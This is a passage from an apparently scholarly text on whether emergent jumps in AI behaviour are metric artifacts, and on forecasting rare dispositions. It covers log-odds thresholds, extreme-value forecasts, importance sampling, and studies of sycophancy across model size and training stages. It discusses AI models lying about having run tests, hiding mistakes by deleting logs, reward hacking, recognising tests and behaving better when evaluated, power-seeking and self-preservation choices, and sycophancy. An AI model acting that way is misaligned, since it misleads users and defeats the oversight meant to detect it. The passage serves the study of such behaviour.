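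Scoring starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. On the paper's main example, a science benchmark, this probability rose closely with compute for about 90% of questions (a correlation above 0.75). The scoring program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, after which only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score made little difference. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong grades further weakened the relationship with compute. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

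Rescaling makes the score harder to predict because the score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the main wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaled over those two options, the correct answer gets 67%, and the model passes. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but its share has dropped to 44%, so the model fails. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the particular wrong answers change, which the scaling law for pretraining loss does not cover.

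This finding weakens the advice to use continuous metrics. The Brier score is continuous and can make a jump disappear, but it was at least as hard to predict from compute as the rescaled probabilities it was built from. The finding also supports Du and colleagues' objection to work that measured only the correct options. During training, a model may assign higher probability to both correct and incorrect options because it is learning how answers to such questions usually sound. The probability of the correct option then rises steadily while the model gets no better at telling the options apart.

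Sudden jumps are also only one way a score can depart from a smooth trend. Lourie and colleagues found that 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably. Of the other 28, some showed sudden breakthroughs, while on others performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated or had no trend. The p^n formula cannot explain a decline, because p^n always rises when p does. The 2026 book *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one way averaging can mislead. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. As models grow, accuracy drops from 60% to 40% on the easy questions and rises from 20% to 40% on the hard ones, so the overall score stays at 40%. If both halves then improve, the benchmark score seems to jump after a period of no progress.

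Work published in 2026 mostly takes a middle position. In their newer paper, Lourie and colleagues conclude that well-chosen metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in benchmark scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on individual tasks is still hard to extrapolate even with carefully built metrics, and proposes dropping fixed formulas for the curves.

### Knowing where the threshold is

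Some of the jumps reported in 2022, including GPT-3's on arithmetic, therefore resulted from the scoring. Others, such as the thresholds on exam questions and in learning biographies, remain under continuous metrics. A jump that results from the scoring can still matter in practice. A 20-token command that deletes old files is useful only if every token is right, and one wrong character in a folder name may delete the wrong files. For someone who needs such commands, the change from 1% to 82% in the table is a real change in what the model is good for, even though the underlying skill improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgments of quality might have thresholds too.

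For forecasting, whether anyone can predict where a jump will come matters more than whether the jump is "real". With exact match, people often can, because the length of the answer is known, the formula gives the loss at which the score will rise sharply, and a large enough test can detect the first rare successes. The rough forecast for three-digit addition worked because the two smaller models already got a few sums right. If a small test had shown zero for both, there would have been nothing to extrapolate from.

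The threshold of 2.2 for exam questions is different, because Du and colleagues found it by training models that crossed it. Other developers can't simply reuse the number, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have similar capabilities even when their size, architecture or tokenizer differs, but only if the pretraining data is the same. Developers often change the data from one model to the next. Marin's benchmark forecasts for its Delphi models have a related limit, because the curve they use works only if it was fitted to some models whose benchmark scores had already climbed.

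Before any model has crossed the threshold, researchers can see from a smooth curve that something is improving, but not when the improvement will start to matter. In 2022, for example, Wei and colleagues could see the loss falling on tasks where scores were flat, but could not say which model would succeed first. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking inside the network for measurements that begin to change before the score does. Such a measurement could give earlier warning, but researchers would still need to know what value it reaches just before success, which they usually learn from a model that has already succeeded.

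## Whether the metric explanation applies to dispositions

The metric-artifact account is about abilities, but some people have also taken it as reassurance about dispositions. The essay *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* begins with two children trying hopelessly to mislead their parent at hide-and-seek. Its author takes this as a reminder that most capabilities develop slowly, and is sure that if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, "we will see it coming from far away".

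The metric explanation is partly right for dispositions. A tendency can rise steadily for a long time without showing up in tests, and a finer measurement can reveal the rise. But with dispositions, people sometimes care about the yes-or-no score itself, and the underlying quantity doesn't have to keep moving in one direction.

### How a steady rise can look like a sudden appearance

Graders usually score misbehavior yes or no, such as whether the model lied about having run the tests. The rate p of such lies can be so small that the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are a more useful scale. Even odds are 0 on this scale, and each drop of 2 divides the odds by about 7.4. The scale also suits training because, in the idealized formula for RL, a fixed advantage in the grader's score adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

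Suppose the log-odds of a bad habit start at −12 and rise by 2 with each new version of a model. An evaluator samples 1,000 responses from each version.

| Log-odds | Chance per response | Expected cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.0006% | 0 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 2 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 18 |
| −2 | 12% | 119 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 |

The evaluator would probably find no problems in the first three versions, a couple of odd cases that might be grading errors in the next, and increasingly alarming results after that, even though the log-odds changed by the same amount with each version. The S-shaped conversion from log-odds to rates and the limited sample are enough to produce this pattern, without the exact-match formula's requirement that a long answer be entirely correct.

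Finding no cases in 1,000 responses also doesn't rule out a true rate as high as about 0.3%, because a test of that size would still find nothing about one time in 20 at that rate. On the log-odds scale, the evaluator can't distinguish −12 from −6 with much confidence. At −12, they would need about 163,000 responses to expect one case.

Automated grading can add another threshold. Researchers studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general, often have another model rate answers for alignment, then count the answers that score below 30 out of 100. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that its judge used only about ten different values, so the rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. These rates could not distinguish models trained on insecure code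 from models trained on educational code.

Researchers sometimes apply a threshold to a continuous measurement. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions that have four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one question, a student says they will judge the model's advice by how many references it includes, and the misaligned answer maximizes that number at the expense of the student's paper. The probability of choosing the misaligned answer is continuous, but the study labels a fine-tuned model as having acquired the failure only if that probability rises significantly and by more than it drifts under harmless fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to ignore noise, but it would make a steady rise appear as a switch from "no" to "yes".

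*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of GPT-4o that had learned reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend) with a baseline version. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. On the same test questions, however, an internal activity pattern that the paper associates with a "toxic persona" was noticeably stronger in the reward-hacking model than in the baseline, though still weaker than in models that had become broadly misaligned. The metric explanation fits this case well, because a continuous measurement revealed a difference that the test scores did not.

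### When the act is itself a threshold

When a model gets four digits of a five-digit sum right, partial credit can show its progress, but an AI agent deciding whether to delete a log file to hide its mistake will either delete it or not.

Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the most probable token. If the decision to delete a file depends on a single token, the agent never deletes the file when the log-odds of deletion are −0.1 and always does when they are +0.1. The harm therefore changes as abruptly as the score, and a smoother metric would not make the change in harm more gradual.

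Developers can also let the model choose at random in proportion to its probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the choice is. In a choice between two tokens, the log-odds are divided by the temperature. Suppose training moves the log-odds of deletion from −1 to +1. At a temperature of 1, the rate of deletion goes from 27% to 73%. At a temperature of 0.1, it goes from 0.005% to 99.995%. The same change in the model can therefore look moderate or nearly total, depending on the temperature, which is not part of the model.

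As with benchmark questions, the average rate of a behavior rises gradually if the behavior becomes more likely than not at different points in training for different situations. But a company may run thousands of copies of one agent with the same instructions on nearly identical tasks, and the behavior could become more likely than not in all of them at about the same point.

Greedy decoding can mislead in the other direction when evaluators use it to test a model whose users will get random sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around their training. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B,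 the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The Llama model also looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

Whether a threshold is an artifact depends on how people will use the model. A test that uses greedy decoding is too coarse for a product that samples at random, but accurate for a product that also decodes greedily. Wei makes a similar point about abilities in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that researchers should focus on the metric that best captures the behavior they care about. Wei considers a smooth substitute very valuable if it helps predict that metric, but had seen no substantial evidence that researchers could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

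### No correct answer to aim for

Training on arithmetic has a fixed target, so if the probability of the correct sum has been rising, there is reason to expect it to keep rising. A disposition has no fixed target, so its rate may rise, fall or change direction, depending on what the grader rewards and how well the model can perform each behavior.

Suppose an honest admission of failure earns 0.7 points from a grader, while a false report of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and 0 if not. For a model whose lies succeed half the time, lying earns 0.5 points on average, so training makes it more honest. For a more capable model whose lies succeed 90% of the time, lying earns 0.9 points, so the same training makes it less honest. Training begins to favor lying once the success rate passes 70%. The model's skill at lying improves smoothly throughout, but someone who tracked only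 the rate of lying in the weaker models would see it falling and wrongly predict that it would keep falling.

*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* describes this as competition between heuristics. A simple rule may work best for small models with little data, while a more complex rule works better for larger models. A model may switch internally to the complex rule as that rule becomes more predictive. The essay looks for tasks where the simple rule produces good behavior today but a complex rule that scores better would produce bad behavior.

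This problem is more serious for forecasting than a coarse score. Evaluators can correct for a coarse score by measuring the log-odds, but in this example the log-odds themselves would have fallen until the success rate passed 70%. To anticipate the reversal, evaluators would have had to measure how often the grader believed the model's lies.

### Models that recognize a test

The metric explanation assumes a stable relation between the underlying quantity and the score. For example, with a 20-token answer, the same accuracy per token always gives about the same exact-match score. In a test of a disposition, this relation may not be stable if the model behaves differently when it recognizes the test.

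Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in 0.02% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes half of an evaluator's tests, the measured rate is about 1%. If a later version recognizes 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.04%. The evaluator would record a 25-fold improvement even though the model's behavior toward real users had not changed.

Models easily recognize many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py.

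That experiment measures whether a model can spot a test when asked. Williams and colleagues also looked for signs that models think about being tested without being asked. In two groups of alignment tests, 62% and 76% of the transcripts contained metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. In real conversations the rate was 0.12%. Metagaming does not always change what a model does, but an automated monitor flagged it as affecting decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulations built from real conversations.

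A continuous metric does not solve this problem, because if an artificial-looking prompt makes a model more cautious, that caution may lower the probability of a bad answer as well as the number of bad answers. More realistic prompts help more. When the researchers started from real conversations and had the model write the next reply, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

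### Small rates over long tasks

Many current models work as agents and take thousands of steps on one task. If the chance of a serious violation is p at each step and the steps are independent, then the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. At a tenth of that rate, the chance falls to about 10%, and at ten times the rate a violation is almost certain. Yet a test of 1,000 single steps at the original rate would find no violations nine times out of ten.

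The formula has the same form as the one for exact match, with a run without violations in place of a perfect answer, so a gradual change in the violation rate per step again produces a steep change in the chance of such a run. Here the steep curve is the one that matters, because one violation is enough to make the run a failure.

The same arithmetic applies across many separate conversations. Angell and colleagues note that if a product answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, it fails once a day on average.

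Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose violations can occur in only 1% of tasks, and each step of those tasks has a 1 in 100 chance of one. The average rate across all tasks is still 1 in 10,000 per step. Over 10,000 steps, nearly all of those tasks would include a violation, so the overall figure would be about 1% instead of 63%. Forecasting behavior over a long task therefore requires knowing how the risk is spread across tasks as well as its average.

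### Perez and Nanda's proposal and the reply

In a September 2022 post, "We may be able to see sharp left turns coming", Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda suggested using smooth curves as a warning about dispositions. They pointed to seven BIG-Bench tasks on which scores turned sharply upward at a certain model size, although the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) had risen smoothly. They proposed that researchers track the log-likelihood of behaviors such as power-seeking in the same way. Researchers might then see a problem developing and try out remedies before any model behaved that way.

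One commenter asked at what perplexity anyone would have predicted each jump. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information as the smooth curves in the post, and nothing on those curves marked a critical point. The commenter also objected that the post showed these curves only for tasks with jumps. If the curves for tasks without jumps look just as smooth, smoothness does not help tell the two kinds of task apart.

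A clarification added to the post limits the claim to using the direction of the trend to predict *whether* a dangerous behavior will eventually emerge, not *when*. Another commenter was more optimistic about timing, and thought a forecaster could use the definition of success, the length of the answers and the spread of the model's probabilities to estimate where a jump would occur. As a fair test, they proposed asking people who had not seen a large model's scores to predict them from smaller models. Later evidence on abilities is mixed. The rough forecast for three-digit addition succeeded, but multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

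The commenter's question about the critical point is easier to answer for a yes-or-no disposition than for exam questions. Once evaluators know the log-odds of the behavior, they can calculate how many cases to expect in any number of conversations. At log-odds of −6.9, for instance, the behavior occurs in about one conversation in 1,000. They don't need to train a model that crosses a threshold to find out where it is. But they still can't calculate the next model's log-odds, so they have to rely on a trend that may reverse.

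They also need to measure the right thing. One person in the discussion asked what the equivalent of log-likelihood would be for concealing abilities or hacking a graphics processor's firmware, which have no single answer to score. Another compared the proposal to estimating the chance that a chimpanzee would invent algebra. The estimate would be close to zero and wouldn't indicate that a closely related species was about to do it.

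Commenters also disagreed about dispositions themselves. One expected deception to change more smoothly than the benchmark scores, because larger combinations of skills tend to average out. Another thought it far from obvious whether deception would depend on one mechanism in the network or on many, and with only one there would be less to average.

### The probability of a fixed bad answer

Researchers can write out a bad answer and calculate the model's probability for it in a single pass. This works even if the probability is one in a trillion, too low to detect with any feasible amount of sampling.

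As with exam questions, this number may rise only because the model is getting better at writing coherent answers of any kind. One reply to Perez and Nanda cited 2022 data from Wei and colleagues, in which the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to one set of questions rose together and diverged only at a little over 10^22 FLOPs.

Researchers now usually compare a model's probabilities for a bad answer and a good one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* pairs a misaligned answer with an aligned one of the same length for each prompt, then subtracts the average log-probability of the aligned answers from that of the misaligned ones. It also examines the two averages separately, because the difference can grow when the model merely becomes less likely to use the wording of the good answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026)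 uses a similar difference, averaged per token, but notes that this measure does not directly estimate how often a model will produce misaligned text. It therefore also has its models write freely, and counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge also finds it coherent.

This caution is justified, because a fixed answer is only one of many ways to misbehave. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its responses and spreads those lies evenly over 100 wordings, so that each wording has a probability of 0.01%. Its successor lies in 2% of its responses but uses 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.002%. The rate of lying has doubled, but the probability of the specific lie that the researchers wrote down has fallen to a fifth.

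A smooth metric averaged over many prompts can also rank two models in the opposite order from how they behave. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident but wrong model can get a better perplexity than a hesitant model that is more accurate. Something similar could happen with honesty. Suppose one model gives the honest option 51% probability in each of 100 two-way choices, while another gives it 99% in 90 of them and 10% in the other ten. The second model has a much lower average loss on the honest options, 0.24 nats compared with 0.67. But under greedy decoding, the first model is honest every time and the second lies ten times.

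### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the gap between a test of perhaps 1,000 queries and a product that receives billions. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behavior being studied. Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, so they forecast the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

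The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p for the worst query shrinks roughly as a power law as the number of queries grows. They fit this relationship to the ten worst queries in the small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the forecast looks like this:

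| Queries | Exponent | Chance on the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

An evaluator who took one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the evaluator could predict from the elicitation probabilities that some query among 100,000 would go wrong about once in 60 attempts.

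The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. The large misses involved small probabilities, since the average absolute error was always below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

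They also tested dispositions, writing 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that offered two actions, one of them power-seeking, self-preserving or an attempt to copy itself elsewhere. A model that always picks the more probable option would switch to the bad action once its probability passed 0.5. The method's forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler model. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had passed 0.5, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

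Forecasting how many prompts would pass 0.5 was harder. The typical error was about 11-fold, though the simpler forecasting model was off by a factor of more than 10,000. These are useful forecasts of something that had not yet happened in the test, and some of the best evidence that dispositions can be predictable below the threshold. But the questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

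Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which has the weakness described above. As a check, the researchers sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The method still worked, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst query would pass a probability of 0.5.

The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Users may find new applications, and attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Jones and colleagues did not test either change, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. More importantly for continuity, the method forecasts what happens when *the same model* receives more queries. It gives no estimate for the next checkpoint or release unless someone measures that model as well.

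### Measuring the rate itself

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecasting from directly estimating the probability of an individual rare event. Angell and colleagues estimate that probability using importance sampling, without relying on a fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 2 in the unsafe one, each harmful sample counts as only 1/5,000 of a case. The method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also measured sycophancy and hallucination in two models more accurately than ordinary sampling, especially where the behavior was rare.

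The results show that such a rate depends heavily on wording. Asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rephrasings, the chance was 19%. That is a change of more than 12 in the log-odds, as large as the climb from −12 to 0 in the earlier example, with no change in the model. An evaluator who tracks a single prompt from version to version could therefore mistake a quirk of phrasing for a trend. Measuring many phrasings helps, since estimates from 30% of the rephrased queries predicted the worst risks in the other 70% well.

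The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that do not reason before answering. Newer work removes some of these restrictions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates rare failures in an AI agent given a fixed input, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of extreme resource use in 12 models without access to their weights.

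Williams and colleagues forecast how an upcoming model will behave by taking conversations with the current model and having the new one write the next reply. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A test of 1,000 conversations would probably have shown no cases at either rate.

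Even this approach misses very rare failures. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the bias. But that would not be enough if a new model's tools create an opportunity for misbehavior that did not exist in earlier conversations.

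## How dispositions vary with model size and capability

Researchers have compared models of different sizes on sycophancy far more often than on deception or power-seeking, because sycophancy is easy to test. They ask a model a question with and without the user's opinion attached and see whether the answer changes. An influential comparison from 2022 found more sycophancy in larger models, but several recent ones found less. Much of this conflict arises because the studies define sycophancy differently.

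### The 2022 curves

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write the test questions, which let them cover many behaviors with little manual work. In the sycophancy questions, users introduce themselves, state their views and ask about politics, philosophy or language research. For example, a linguist who distrusts neural networks might ask whether the field is on the wrong track. The model chooses between two answers, and its score is how often it picks the one that fits the user's views. A model whose answers didn't depend on those views would score about 50%.

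*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues as evidence that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) neither added to nor removed this agreement. It also cites a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and others, in which Google's larger PaLM base models were sycophantic, and increasingly so with size.

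Perez and colleagues also asked models about self-preservation, a goal that researchers often group with power-seeking. One reader of their chart noted that, before any RLHF, the smaller models all stayed close to 50%, while those with 22 and 52 billion parameters reached about 60%. Those two higher points could be the start of either a sharp or a gradual increase. They also measure only what the models said when asked.

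The sycophancy result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. In the 2023 post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and a newer one, davinci-002, 53.5%. After a reader pointed out a difference in how the prompt ended, a rerun gave 56.7% and 52.6%. Only some later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

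One possible explanation is that the 2022 models with zero steps of RLHF were not plain base models. Commenters noted that the paper cites a training recipe whose first step teaches a model to act as if it had read fourteen conversations with a polite assistant. If so, the curve may partly show that larger models imitate that assistant better.

The pretraining data may matter too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2022 questions on three open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found agreement of 71% to 72%. These models are far smaller than davinci but agreed much more often, although the paper averaged over all three topics and used another model to judge the answers.

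### Correlations with general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' safety scores with their general capability and with their training compute. To measure capability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, math and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capabilities score. For instance, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

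Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched (Spearman's correlation). They set up every safety score so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing moral considerations) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 33% |
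| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power-seeking in text adventure games) | −46% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −67% |

More capable models showed more knowledge of ethics, but also more sycophancy and power-seeking. The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same in base models, at −66%, so chat training alone does not explain it.

The result for power-seeking is weaker. With 26 models, a rough 95% range for the true correlation is −7% to −73%, even if we treat related models as independent. Ren and colleagues also found few large differences between models on MACHIAVELLI. A more competent player might gain more power in a game without being any more inclined to seek it.

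A rank correlation also provides no evidence of smoothness. Suppose five models, in order of capability, flatter users in 1%, 2%, 3%, 60% and 61% of conversations. The rank correlation is perfect, but the rate jumps 57 percentage points between the third model and the fourth.

### Holding a position under pressure

Newer studies often test whether a model gives up a position it has already taken. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested 17 models this way with a new benchmark, SYCON Bench. In one part, the model must defend an assigned position in a debate while the user keeps disagreeing without giving reasons. Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters held out for an average of 0.83, 3.65 and 4.90 turns out of five. Training in step-by-step reasoning also helped. DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 lasted 4.85 turns, compared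 with 4.16 for its ordinary chat model v3.

Some of this improvement may be better instruction-following, because the models were instructed to hold the position. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. When told to reason as a third person named Andrew, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model held the position for 4.02 turns, longer than the 14-billion-parameter model did with the standard prompt.

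Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, their term for post-training, amplifies sycophancy. But in the debates, the effect depended heavily on model size. The table shows how often models that had taken the assigned side kept it after the user first disagreed.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 94% | 45% |
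| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 100% | 98% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 89% | 100% |

The pattern was different when users built a stereotype into a question and then defended it. Tuned models gave in sooner than their base versions at every size, except for Gemma. The tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma lasted 2.36 turns, longer than the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama (1.39) or GPT-4o (1.23). In a third test, where the user's question contained a false assumption, tuning had no clear effect.

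*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) helps explain why size and tuning interact, using a much larger comparison of 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was given two-option questions that it had already answered correctly, with an added claim that the other option was right. On average, the claim overturned 55% of the correct answers when it came from an expert and 17% when it came from a user who was very unsure. Stating that the user was a professor, without naming an answer, overturned fewer than 1%.

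For each question they measured the model's margin:

margin = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

The model changes its answer when the claim pushes this margin below zero. If a small model has a margin of 3 and a claim lowers it by 4, the model switches. A larger model with a margin of 9 keeps its answer even if the same claim lowers its margin by 6. Evaluators who counted only switches would conclude that the larger model was harder to influence, although the claim lowered its margin by more.

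The margin typically grew by 7.68 in tuned models and 2.88 in base models from the smallest to the largest model in a family. Tuned models also became somewhat less sensitive to pressure as they grew, while base models became slightly more sensitive. As a result, larger tuned models switched less often, but base models' switching rate showed no clear trend with size.

At matched sizes, tuning made models more resistant to pressure in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Where tuning made models below 7 billion parameters less resistant, it typically raised their switching rate under the most effective kind of pressure by 42 percentage points. As size increased, the effect of tuning changed from harmful to beneficial and stayed beneficial in only two of the six families. In the other four, it went back and forth.

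Resistance can also change sharply while size stays fixed. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) switched off 20 neurons in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the share of multi-turn test questions on which the model gave in to the user fell from 36.7% to 0%. But the test had only 30 questions, and the same change made the model less likely to correct errors in a single exchange.

Honesty differs from standing by a correct answer. De Marez and colleagues cite results from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty by comparing what models say under pressure with what they believe. Across thirty frontier models, scaling improved accuracy but not honesty.

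### Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers people rate higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tracked three forms of sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with RL. The model became more likely to give warmer feedback on work the user likes and to repeat a user's mistake, such as discussing a John Donne poem as if Sylvia Plath had written it. Sharma and colleagues report no such increase in changing a factual answer to match the user's guess. Sycophancy was also present before RL began, so they think pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

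They also sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt from an older model and used the same grader to keep the highest-scoring one. This reduced both how often the model repeated users' mistakes and how often it changed factual answers. Repetition of mistakes thus rose under RL but fell under selection with the same grader, although the starting models and the prompts also differed.

Preference data can contain incentives both to agree with the user and to be truthful. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. All else equal, people also preferred truthful answers.

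Yang and colleagues tested their three open models at every major training stage, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

Different forms of sycophancy also moved in opposite directions. Between the base and final versions of Tülu 3, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers when challenged fell from 59% to 46%, but its agreement with users' opinions rose from 72% to 94%. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came during a last stage of RL on tasks with checkable answers. Such training rewards correct answers rather than agreement, so the increase looks like a side effect.

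This is good evidence that preference training is not the only cause, but all three models are small. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, so that training may have influenced them indirectly.

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured two different behaviors. The first is deferring to a claim that appears in the prompt alongside the question. The team tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Base models already deferred to such claims, and a claim from a professor influenced them more than one from an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons, repeated on different models and datasets, base and finished models agreed on which claim had more influence in 196 of 200 cases.

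The second behavior is abandoning a correct answer when challenged. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The effect of each training stage depended on the recipe. In Tülu 3, the model gave in most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while in OLMo 2 it gave in more after every stage.

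They also ran the prompt test on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models were only slightly firmer than smaller ones, but post-training multiplied firmness at every size. Size mattered less here than in the comparison of 56 models, perhaps because that comparison included models as small as 0.3 billion parameters.

### When human feedback makes it worse

Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF increases sycophancy, starting from the idealized formula for RL given earlier, in which training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β). Here r is the answer's score, and a smaller β means stronger optimization. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those agreeing answers, m₀ its average over the other answers, and Z its average over all answers. Then

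change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

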